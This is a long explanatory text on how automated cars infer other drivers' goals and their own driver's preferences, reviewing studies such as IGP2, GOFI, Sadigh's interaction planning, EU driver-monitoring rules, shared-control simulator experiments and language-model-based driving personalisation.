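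Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated situations, varying the starting positions and speeds 100 times in each. They compared it with a planner that predicts every vehicle will keep its lane and speed after its current manoeuvre, and with one that always waits until oncoming vehicles with priority have passed. The figures are average driving times in seconds.

| Situation | IGP2 | Expects constant speed | Always waits |
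|---|---|---|---|
| A car ahead is about to leave the road | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Entering a road at a junction | 7.24 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging near a queue at a traffic light | 10.83 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

Goal recognition saved almost no time in the first situation, where every planner changed lanes anyway. It saved the most at the junction, where another car slowed to turn but had to let a third car pass first. IGP2 recognised the turn, predicted the wait and used the gap, while the constant-speed planner held back until the turning car had almost stopped. Goal recognition still worked when the researchers deleted a whole lane change from the record of what the car had seen.

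Another comparison shows why a controller should also plan for less likely goals. A version of IGP2 that planned only for each vehicle's most probable goal was even faster than the full version at the roundabout (8.36 seconds) and in the merge (10.40 seconds). But when the researchers made the other vehicle slow down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerate straight ahead, this version crashed in 2 to 3% of runs, while the full version never crashed.

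A large caveat to these results is that the simulated drivers chose their manoeuvres from the same library that IGP2 searches, so the system's main assumption about drivers was true by construction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), a review from the same research programme, describes a later goal recogniser, GRIT, which uses decision trees so that it is fast and easy to verify. Its developers evaluated it on recorded traffic in four urban scenarios from two datasets.

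### The car that stops for no visible reason

In the merging test, a car stops short of the junction and leaves a gap. Stopping there makes no sense for a driver who wants to go straight on or turn, so IGP2 adds the possibility that the driver wants to let the automated car in. The automated car then pulls into the gap.

*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar but more dangerous scene. The stopped driver wants to turn across the road, has forgotten to indicate and is waiting for an oncoming vehicle. A building hides that vehicle from the automated car, so pulling into the gap could cause a collision.

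Their system, GOFI, extends IGP2 by repeating the comparison of plans for every combination of a goal and a possible hidden obstacle, as in the table with the pedestrian. Hanna and colleagues set the prior for a hidden obstacle at 0.1, low enough that the car wouldn't drive as if every lorry hid someone. They ran GOFI in four simulated scenarios. In one, which closely resembles the lorry example, a vehicle slows for a pedestrian and blocks the automated car's view of them.

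The baseline used the same inference method but did not account for hidden obstacles. It gave the true goal the lowest probability of all the methods, and in one scenario it inferred the wrong goal. GOFI never inferred the wrong goal, and its planner completed more runs without a collision than the baseline in every scenario. In some further tests, the obstacle eventually came into the car's view. GOFI had no collisions in those tests, but the baseline still crashed in some runs because it replanned only once a second and detected the danger too late.

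Considering hidden obstacles can make goal recognition less accurate when there aren't any. Hanna and colleagues reran two scenarios with an empty road and a different true goal, and the simpler baseline recognised the goal more accurately than GOFI. The computation also grows quickly, because GOFI makes two plans for each combination of goal and occupied blind spots, and every blind spot doubles the number of combinations. With three goals and five blind spots, it makes 2 × 3 × 32 = 192 plans for a single vehicle, although it can compute them in parallel.

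### Learning what drivers value

The designers of IGP2 wrote its reward function themselves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates one from recorded behaviour instead. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, credits the original idea to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán and dates its modern formulation to 2000. A widely used later version assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones, which allows for mistakes and noisy observations:

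P(trajectory) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

Each f is a measurable feature of the trajectory, such as its duration or its distance from a cyclist, and each w is the weight the driver gives that feature. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

In an invented example, a driver behind a cyclist can pass or stay back. When passing saves 10 seconds and takes a metre of room from the cyclist, she passes half the time. In this model, that means she values the two options equally, so 10 seconds are worth one metre to her. When passing saves 20 seconds and still takes one metre, she passes 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 2, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88. The only weights that fit both observations are 0.2 per second saved and 2 per metre of room. The car can now predict that if passing saved 15 seconds, the difference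 would be 1 and she would pass 73% of the time, even though nobody has recorded her in that situation.

Engineers can estimate separate weights for individual drivers to give the car a numerical description of each driver's style. The survey also mentions work that learns a different reward function for each kind of scenario. This may predict behaviour better, but it weakens the claim that the weights describe what a driver values. If a driver's trade-off between seconds and metres changes at every junction, the formula is closer to a summary of her habits.

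### Planning on being noticed

IGP2's simulations draw a trajectory for each vehicle before trying out what the automated car might do. The van driver in such a simulation won't change her route because the car edges out. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put her response inside the plan. If c is the car's plan and h is the human driver's, their method solves two problems, one inside the other:

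h*(c) = the h that maximises R_driver(c, h)

c* = the c that maximises R_car(c, h*(c))

The first line predicts the driver's best response to any plan the car might adopt. The second picks the plan whose predicted response is best for the car. The driver's reward function comes from inverse reinforcement learning on one person's demonstrations in a driving simulator. It uses simple features such as speed, heading, position in the lane and closeness to the other car.

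In work by Sadigh and colleagues, a baseline planner treated the human driver as a moving obstacle and merged behind her. Their new planner predicted that she would brake, so it merged ahead of her. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. The researchers' study with human drivers suggested that the planner could produce the intended changes in behaviour.

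The method relies heavily on the assumption that the other driver will brake. It assumes she can foresee the car's plan over the next few moments and will respond sensibly. A confident merge is most dangerous for a driver who is looking at her phone, because she does neither.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) partly address this by having the car test the other driver. The car inches forward at a junction, or nudges towards the next lane, and uses her reaction to estimate her driving style or attentiveness. They found that this gave significantly better estimates than only watching her. In the junction example, the car could learn more about the van driver from one second of edging out than from several seconds of following the cyclist. The car must still be able to abandon the manoeuvre if she doesn't react.

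### How much she cares about the car

A driver may slow down to avoid a crash or simply to be kind. The road-crossing model of Markkula and colleagues had no term for other people's time, and so no room for kindness. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) added one by using *social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology of how much weight people give to others' outcomes:

utility = own reward × cos φ + other's reward × sin φ

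The angle φ describes how a driver weighs her own interests against another person's. At 0° she considers only herself, at 45° she weights both equally, and at 90° she considers only the other person. At a negative angle she gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose that slowing down would leave the van driver 2 units worse off and the automated car 3 units better off. At 0° her utility from slowing is −2, so she keeps going. At 45° it is −1.41 + 2.12 = 0.71, so she slows. Her choice changes at about 34°. If she slows, the car has some evidence that her angle is above 34°, and it can use that estimate a few seconds later to predict whether she will also let it finish passing. The car should treat the estimate as uncertain, since she may have slowed for the pedestrian behind the lorry.

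### She thinks that I think

The van driver's decision also depends on what she expects the automated car to do. If she thinks it will yield, she has no reason to slow down. If the car infers this, it can predict that she will keep going. This *recursive reasoning* can continue indefinitely, since she may also consider what the car infers about her expectations.

Driving systems model only part of the reasoning that drivers do about each other. A constant-speed prediction attributes no thoughts to the other driver. IGP2 attributes a goal to her, but when it works out her route, it assumes that every other vehicle keeps its lane and speed. In the planner of Sadigh and colleagues, she responds to the car's plan but doesn't try to influence the car. Treating the encounter as a game in which each player reasons about the other would take too much computation, and it would describe people poorly,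 because they don't solve such games while driving.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and many researchers have recently tried to give it to machines. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, examines when it is useful. He cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler settings. The extra reasoning uses computing power, and stopping at the wrong level can lead to a false conclusion. In Gurney's model, the machine needs to reason about another mind only if the two parties hold different information. Complexity makes such reasoning more valuable, as does a belief that one party is much more sophisticated than the other.

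Gurney's model covers a single conflict between two parties, and he offers no driving results, but the model applies quite well to driving. On an open road with clear priority, a car can predict what a van will do from its lane and speed. When the two meet in a street too narrow for both, each driver's move depends on what they expect the other to do, and a further step of reasoning may be worth the extra computation.

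He also cites, as a warning, a programme in which the American defence research agency DARPA tried to build AI coaches with a theory of mind for search and rescue teams. People turned out to be able to do the test tasks well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind could contribute little. A driving benchmark made up mostly of lane keeping would hide the value of inferring other drivers' goals in the same way.

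Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that a system which predicts trajectories by recognising patterns can't explain why people move as they do, and that understanding people might help in rare situations where data are scarce. But he admits it is unclear how a theory of mind learned from observation could make up for a lack of observations, unless someone builds in prior knowledge.

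One of his principles is that a machine with no evidence about a person should start by simulating what it would do in her place. IGP2 already comes close to this, because it plans for other drivers with the manoeuvres it uses for itself. This is convenient but slightly worrying, since an automated car doesn't get tired or forget to check a mirror as a human driver might. Cuzzolin notes that researchers have begun to apply theory of mind to trajectory prediction and to the safety of automated cars, and that several start-ups work on it. So far this work has clarified the research questions for driving but produced little evidence that deeper reasoning about minds improves prediction on the road.

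### Predicting without goals

Many predictors forecast movement without explicitly inferring drivers' goals. A neural network receives the road layout and the last few seconds of each vehicle's movement, and learns from large datasets which movements tend to follow. It may use the same cues as IGP2, but its output need not represent what the driver wants.

Predicting a single trajectory fails at a junction. Suppose 30% of vehicles turn and end up 20 metres to the left of those that go straight on. A network trained to minimise the average squared error will predict a point 6 metres to the left, where no vehicle ends up. Better predictors output several trajectories with a probability for each. This makes predicting trajectories more like inferring goals, because a set of trajectories that all end in the side road is close to the goal "turn left". Some networks predict goals explicitly.

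The two approaches still differ when conditions change. If a fallen tree blocks the side road, a system that has inferred the van driver's goal can work out what other route she might take. A network that has learned only which movements usually follow braking depends on its training data having included something similar.

Albrecht and colleagues (IGP2) and Hanna and colleagues (GOFI) compared their systems only with simple rules and altered versions of the same systems, so their experiments don't show whether these systems predict better than neural networks. Hanna and colleagues call the accuracy of learned predictors impressive, but object that such predictors are hard to interpret and may do badly when conditions differ from those in training. The gap-taking comparison described earlier doesn't settle this either, because it covered only one type of decision.

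Inferring a driver's goal should matter more for predictions several seconds ahead than for the next second. A van that brakes at 3 metres per second squared is only 1.5 metres short of its constant-speed position after one second, but 24 metres short after four. Almost any sensible predictor will therefore do for the next second, and a fast learned one has the advantage of covering every kind of road user. Several seconds ahead, the van's position depends mostly on why the driver braked, so inferring a goal has the best chance of beating a predictor without one, particularly at a junction unlike those in the training data. Someone still needs to run that comparison on recorded human driving.

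### What behaviour can't reveal

Even with unlimited recordings of a driver, the car could not determine both how much she cares about outcomes and how reliably she chooses. In the likelihood formula, β multiplies the difference in reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. The driver who passes the cyclist 88% of the time may have a reward difference of 2 and a β of 1, or she may care twice as much about everything and choose half as reliably, with a reward difference of 4 and a β of 0.5.

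*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this kind of rescaling as harmless because it doesn't change which outcomes a person prefers. In the cyclist example, ten seconds are still worth one metre of room. But rescaling causes trouble when someone compares rewards between people. If an engineer doubles the units of the van driver's own reward and leaves the automated car's alone, slowing lowers her reward by 4 and raises the car's by 3. The angle at which she would slow rises from 34° to 53°, so the same act makes her look far more generous.

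Their main argument concerns something worse than a change of scale. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, there is some planner that connects the two. Applied to a van driver who always slows for cyclists, the same driving fits all of these descriptions:

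- She wants to keep cyclists safe and is good at it.
- She wants nothing, and slowing for cyclists is a fixed habit.
- At every moment she wants to make exactly the movement she makes, for its own sake.
- She wants to hit cyclists and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and all four descriptions still fit.

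Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first description, the sensible one, is no simpler than the others, so simplicity is not a reason to believe it. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits the driver's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" description is that program plus a line or two saying that she wants nothing. The sensible description has to specify real wants and a realistic set of human limitations, which they expect to take a longer program. The description in which she wants to hit cyclists is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost as short. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which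 the sensible description is a single character. They claim only that it holds for reasonable languages, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that can't be learned from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, which would be hard to do without shared assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. For example, people who see a van clip a kerb assume the driver didn't mean to. Engineers can specify that drivers want to arrive, would rather not crash, and can't respond to what they haven't noticed. These assumptions rule out the explanation that a driver who has avoided cyclists for thirty years was trying to hit them and failing.

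This reply is convincing, but it doesn't resolve ordinary ambiguities. Suppose a van driver doesn't slow when the automated car edges out. She may be selfish, or she may be considerate and not have seen it. Either would be a normal driver. A method that explains every error as random noise will tend to get this wrong, because people's errors are often systematic. If she regularly overlooks cyclists, the method will conclude that she doesn't mind passing close to them. Models of what drivers can see and how fast they react can help, since they limit the planner without relying on the behaviour that the car is trying to explain. A small probe can also help, because a driver who hadn't noticed the car will probably brake once she does, while a selfish one will keep coming.

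The remaining ambiguities about the van driver are mostly tolerable, because every description that fits all of her behaviour also predicts all of it. Ambiguities matter more for the car's own driver, whose wishes the car is meant to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result on *regret*, the difference between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved. If an agent can't narrow down someone's reward function, then whatever it does for them, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some possible reward function.

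## How can a car know what its own driver wants?

An automated car has much better evidence about its own driver than about anyone outside. The driver sits in front of its cameras, may be holding its steering wheel, and can tell it things.

Engineers use four kinds of evidence. The table applies each to the driver who is late for work and stuck behind a cyclist.

| Evidence | What the car measures | What it infers | A possible mistake |
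|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and steering sensors | Eyelids, gaze, hands on the wheel | Whether she is awake and attentive | She looks towards the cyclist without noticing him |
| Gaze and head movement | Mirror checks, glances over the shoulder | What she will do in the next few seconds | She is checking on a child in the back |
| Forces on the steering wheel | How hard she turns it, and which way | Whether she agrees with the car's steering | She is only shifting her grip |
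| Spoken or typed instructions | Her words | Her destination, hurry and preferred style | "I'm late" is a complaint, not a request |

### Awake and looking at the road

A dashboard camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the driver's eyelids, head and eyes. Long, slow blinks suggest drowsiness, and a gaze that stays on the lap suggests that the driver is using a phone. Steering sensors can also pick up signs of tiredness, since a tired driver tends to let the car drift and then correct it sharply. If the wheel hasn't moved even slightly for several seconds, the driver's hands may be off it.

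These signs are only loosely connected to drowsiness, so every detector misses some drowsy drivers and warns some alert ones. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings, because drivers are awake most of the time. Suppose a driver is drowsy for 20 minutes out of 1,000, and a detector warns her in 90% of her drowsy minutes and 5% of her alert ones. It will warn her in 18 drowsy minutes and 49 alert ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings will be wrong, and she may start to ignore them.

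The European Union has made such monitoring compulsory. Under its General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, every new car registered since July 2024 must have a drowsiness and attention warning. The regulation set July 2026 as the date from which every new car also needs a distraction warning. The technical rules define drowsiness on a nine-point scale, and the car must warn the driver by point 8, at which she is sleepy and has to make some effort to stay awake. The distraction warning depends on how long she looks down and away from the road. The limit is 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h and 6 seconds at lower speeds. (At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.)

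The regulation also requires these systems to delete their data immediately after processing and forbids manufacturers to pass it on. This protects the driver's privacy, but it makes it hard to use the same data to learn her habits.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, which SAE International would place at Level 2. The car must check from signs such as her hands and gaze that she is still engaged, and step up its warnings if she isn't. A car could satisfy all these rules without any information about where its driver is going or why she is in a hurry.

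### A few seconds before she moves

Drivers usually look before they manoeuvre. Before changing lanes, for example, a driver checks a mirror and may glance over her shoulder. A system can infer the intended manoeuvre from these glances, much as it draws inferences from the van's braking.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on videos of ten drivers' faces, along with information about the road and the car's speed. The network predicted turns and lane changes about 3.5 seconds ahead. Its predictions were correct 90.5% of the time, and it caught 87.4% of the manoeuvres that drivers made.

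Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how the car uses the prediction. A warning about a motorcycle beside her does little harm if the driver wasn't planning to change lanes. But a system that changed lanes for her whenever it predicted that she wanted to would be wrong about one time in ten.

The method also works less well as the car takes over more of the driving. A driver checks her mirrors because she is about to steer, but in a Level 4 car she may be reading instead. Even when she is driving, her glances reveal only her short-term plan, not her reason for it. She looks in the same mirror whether she wants to pass the cyclist because she is late or because cyclists annoy her.

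### Two drivers on one wheel

If the car and its driver both steer, the car can detect whether their goals conflict by measuring the *torque*, or twisting force, that each applies to the wheel. For example, their goals conflict when the driver turns left while the automation turns right.

A driver and the automation commonly divide the steering in one of two ways. Under *haptic shared control*, both apply torque at the same time, so she can feel how the automation is steering and continually correct it. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at any moment, and she takes over by turning the wheel firmly enough.

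In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared drivers' behaviour with their perceptions in a driving simulator at Delft. They wanted to find out whether drivers felt they had meaningful human control, and whether their behaviour at the wheel would reveal it.

They based their questions on *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which translated the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for.

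| Property of the system | What the simulator study asked drivers |
|---|---|
| It has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it | Nothing, because both steering modes had the same one |
| The people and the machine have compatible representations of each other and the situation | Did the car understand your intentions? Did you understand its behaviour? Were you working towards the same goal? |
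| The relevant people have the ability and authority to control it | Did you have sufficient control? |
| Its actions link to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Did you feel responsible for the driving task? |

An ordinary operational design domain is the set of conditions a system can handle, such as motorways in dry weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which the system ought to operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a hammer, which a person can use to hit someone but shouldn't.

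The third property limits blame by requiring that nobody have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who may take the wheel at any time has authority, but if the car alerts her only at the last second, she lacks the ability to use it. The fourth property requires that people who make decisions with moral implications know at the time that they are responsible for them, and that an investigator can later find the decisions behind anything the system did. The simulator study covered only the first of these two requirements.

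#### The motorcyclist

George and colleagues had 24 people drive in virtual reality, using headsets and a steering wheel that could push back. The participants had no pedals and travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a 1.4-kilometre stretch of two-way country road. The other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so they had to keep overtaking in the lane used by oncoming vehicles.

Each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order. The automation steered along a pre-recorded path. In traded control, it stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, about as much force at the rim as it takes to hold up a small apple. It gradually resumed steering after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

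On every automated drive, the car's path led into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect him. The car gave no warning, and only the driver's steering could prevent a crash. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they must intervene if it behaved unsafely. The motorcyclist's position varied so that participants couldn't learn where to expect him.

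After each drive, participants answered the questions in the table and two more, about safety and trust, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the answers with measurements of the driving. One measurement, *conflict*, is the product of the driver's torque and the automation's when they push in opposite directions. If the driver applies 1 newton-metre to the left and the automation applies 0.5 to the right, the conflict is 0.5. If both push left, it is zero.

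The steering mode affected how people drove. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results typically vary.

| Measurement | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Greatest torque the driver applied | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
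| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Conflict, smoothness, distance from the pre-recorded path | No clear difference | |

Shared control looks safer here. Drivers who already had their hands on the wheel and were correcting the car responded sooner and had a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. But part of the difference may come from how George and colleagues measured responses. In shared control, they counted a reaction or takeover from the moment the two torques came into conflict, and in traded control from the moment the driver gained authority over the steering. Time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, and it differed less between the two (p = 0.03).

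#### Feeling understood

Drivers felt less understood by the car when there was more conflict at the wheel (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). Here β is the slope of the relationship after adjusting for the other measurements, the steering mode and differences between participants, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship. The experiment confirmed only this one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings. One false positive among 15 tests would be unsurprising at the usual threshold of 0.05, but this result would also pass a threshold 15 times stricter.

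George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a greater sense of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). They considered whether feeling in control might make people complacent and therefore slow, but that doesn't fit the comparison between modes, where people both felt more in control and reacted faster under shared control. Another explanation is that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which feels more like control. This result wouldn't pass the stricter threshold, so it needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it. If it holds, a designer who chooses a system by asking drivers whether they feel in control could end up with one that they have to correct at the last moment.

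Participants' comments help explain the numbers. Some felt that the car understood them when it seemed to anticipate an overtaking manoeuvre, or when the wheel offered little resistance. They felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early or pushed hard against them. One driver felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into certain moves, and another when traded control left her with nothing to do. Distrust could make people feel more responsible.

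The automation had no model of the driver. It followed its recorded path with the same settings regardless of who was steering or how she had driven before. George and colleagues say that it never truly understood anyone, and that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. This is useful for comfort but worrying for control, because a driver may feel that the car knows she wants to leave the motorcyclist plenty of room when it has only been easy to steer. She could then rely on it to leave that room by itself.

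The sample was small, and all the participants were between 23 and 36 and came from the university's student and research community. Many had little experience of automated cars. They faced no real danger, couldn't brake, and each spent only about 14 minutes driving in the main trials. The researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation. They tested simple versions of both modes, and a traded-control system that sounded an alarm before giving up control might have done better.

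### What Tesla drivers expected

The participants in the simulator knew that the car would make mistakes. Several of the same researchers had earlier studied people who chose to use an imperfect Level 2 system on real roads. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, keeping 99 of 103 transcripts. They used a program to find passages where words about driving tasks, such as "brake", appeared near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car in each passage had done what the driver wanted, which they call tracking the driver's reasons.

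Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

| What the driver reported | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers described feeling unsafe only when the car had failed to do what they wanted, but they also felt safe in 13 cases where it had failed. One driver kept a foot over the accelerator so that he could override sudden braking, and said this was why he felt very safe. Another was puzzled when the car moved into a lane that didn't look any faster, then found ten seconds later that it was. After many such experiences, he attributed the car's odd choices to cleverness.

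These two drivers felt safe for different reasons. The first relied on his ability to intervene, which is close to the third property of meaningful human control. The second had come to trust the car's judgement over his own, even when he didn't understand it. That may be sensible if the car is better at choosing lanes, but it gives him less reason to intervene when the car is wrong.

The counts need careful interpretation. The only evidence of what the car did is the driver's own account, and someone who complains about a frightening stop will naturally report both that it felt unsafe and that it wasn't what she wanted. The search lists for safety and trust also both included the word "comfort". All the interviewees were in Tesla's test programme, and the researchers who first interviewed them found them through social media.

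"Reasons" also has a narrow meaning here. Suryana and colleagues looked at whether the car braked or changed lanes as the driver expected. They didn't ask what she thought counted for or against those actions. By this definition, a car that passes a cyclist closely tracks its driver's reasons if she expected it to pass that way.

### Telling the car

Drivers can tell the car things that no camera could detect, such as that they have a meeting at nine. The difficulty is turning their words into something a controller can use. "Slow down" is fairly easy to interpret, but "I'm tired" might be a request for a gentler ride, a place to stop, or the quickest way home.

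The simplest solution is to sort requests into a few styles. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose an aggressive, normal or conservative style. Each style sets parameters in Apollo, an open-source driving system, which then plans the lane change. The language model can look up similar examples in a database to help with indirect requests.

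Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, combine instructions with a longer-term picture of the driver. They recorded thirty people driving through twenty scenarios in a simulator and asked about their driving history and habits. Their system learned to match each person's answers to the way that person drove, so that it could estimate a new driver's style from a questionnaire. It also learned to adjust that style to requests, using this reward:

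reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. The efficiency score depends on how close the car's speed is to a preferred speed, and the comfort score depends on how smoothly the car steers and accelerates. For each instruction, a language model proposes the weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds within set bounds, and human experts then review them.

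In the cyclist example, with invented numbers, passing now would leave a time to collision of 3 seconds with the oncoming van. Passing scores 0.9 for efficiency and waiting scores 0.3, while both score 1 for comfort. If the driver has said "take your time", the threshold is 4 seconds and the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Passing then scores 0 + 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48, and waiting scores 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.3 = 0.86. If the driver has said "I'm late", the threshold is 2 seconds and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Passing then scores 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95, and waiting scores 0.65.

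Because of what she said, the car now gives more weight to efficiency, as she presumably intended. It also now counts a gap as safe that it used to count as unsafe, which she may not have intended and the cyclist didn't agree to.

The results show a similar trade-off. The car drove about 25% faster on average with aggressive instructions than with conservative ones, but it successfully completed fewer of its test routes (67.4% compared with 71.6%). When Wang and colleagues kept the weights fixed, the instructions made much less difference to the driving. Ten evaluators compared the system's driving with recordings of the people it was meant to resemble, and rated the similarity 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 on average. These tests all took place in simulation. The paper also describes Talk2Drive, an earlier system that used GPT-4 to interpret passengers' commands and reduced how often people took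 over, though only at simple junctions and in parking.

#### Reading between the lines

A human taxi driver would notice that a passenger was ill or anxious even if she gave no instructions. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this ability in a driverless taxi with a small language model that first describes the passenger's state of mind and then chooses a destination and one of three driving styles.

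The researchers asked 226 adults to describe realistic journeys, including what they would say, feel and do. This produced 1,120 records, and the researchers added an equal number of synthetic variations for training. They tested the model on 240 of the real records.

| What the model inferred | Correct |
|---|---|
| Goal (purpose and destination) | 69.8% |
| Urgency | 85.0% |
| Emotional or physical condition | 76.7% |
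| Travel preference | 84.6% |
| Tolerance for risk | 90.4% |
| Destination to give the planner | 81.3% |
| Driving style to give the planner | 85.4% |

The model would send nearly one passenger in five to the wrong kind of place and choose the wrong style for about one in seven. Describing the passenger's state of mind first helped only slightly. A version that skipped this step did worse by about 2 percentage points on destination and 4 on style, or roughly five and ten of the 240 records, respectively.

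One of their cases shows why hurry shouldn't automatically mean aggressive driving. A mother urgently needs to reach a hospital after a family accident, but she is holding a one-month-old baby and asks for a very gentle ride. The correct answer combines high urgency with a conservative driving style, which a system that reacted only to the word "urgent" would miss.

From the passenger's words alone, the model's average accuracy on destination and style was only 51.3%. Adding her personal details, feelings, behaviour and any emergency raised it to 59.0%, and adding a description of the situation raised it to 83.3%. However, these descriptions can contain much of the answer. In the hospital case, the description includes the mother's urgent need to reach the hospital and her anxiety. A real car would have to infer these from cameras and microphones.

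Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with written records, not recordings from inside a car. Another language model, GPT-4o, extracted the "correct" descriptions of each state of mind from what participants had written, so the scores for those descriptions measure agreement with GPT-4o. The passengers themselves reviewed the destinations and styles. Nobody has yet ridden in a car that uses the system. The researchers also warn that two people who both ask for an aggressive style may disagree about how close is too close.

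### Should the car drive as she does?

Copying the driver would avoid many of these problems, because she wouldn't have to explain what she wants. The car could learn it from her driving, with methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, but this assumes that she wants to be driven the way she drives.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption with 15 students in a simulator. In the first session, the students drove. In the second, they rode in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed out quirks in the steering so that nobody would recognise it.

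The students generally preferred a more defensive style than their own. Yet on each task, 80% to 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, and 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The correlation was 0.86 between the style they preferred and the one they thought was theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.40 between the style they thought was theirs and their real one. One student rode in a car that reproduced his own lane change and objected that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

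That student's comment also shows that the preference for caution wasn't universal. On one task, several students drove more defensively than the defensive car but preferred a bolder style than their own. Preferences varied significantly from task to task, so one setting for each person may not be enough. The study had 15 mostly young participants, a simulator that didn't move and only four styles to choose from, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the average difference. It does show that an accurate recording of someone's driving can be a poor guide to what she wants from a car.

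Later research is divided on whether a car should copy its driver's style. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, say earlier studies converge on the view that copying improves the experience, for example by making it more comfortable. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how people like a car to position itself in its lane, found that this held for only some participants. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers liked a more automated system best even though it changed lanes quite differently from how they did, apparently because they didn't have to intervene.

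Some of the disagreement may come from drivers' beliefs about how they drive. If drivers like whatever they think resembles their own driving, they will say they want a car that drives like them, but they may dislike their own driving when researchers replay it without telling them whose it is. Asking drivers for exact settings won't solve this, since *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) notes that most don't know which settings they prefer.

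A better approach is to start from the driver's own style and let her adjust it. *MAVERIC* (2023) does this with a system that can drive more or less aggressively than its user. She only has to say whether the last overtaking manoeuvre was too bold, rather than describe her style correctly or choose a maximum acceleration. The high ratings for *Drive My Way* show that the system drives like particular people, but not that those people would enjoy the ride.

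According to Wang and colleagues, existing systems typically provide a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco", or let the driver adjust some parameters by hand. A preset records a preference without the reason for it. If the driver selects "sport" because she is late and her nine o'clock meeting is then cancelled, she no longer needs to hurry, but the car stays in "sport" until she changes it. The cyclist bears some of the risk when the car hurries but has no control over the setting.

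## Whose reasons should the car follow, and which ones?

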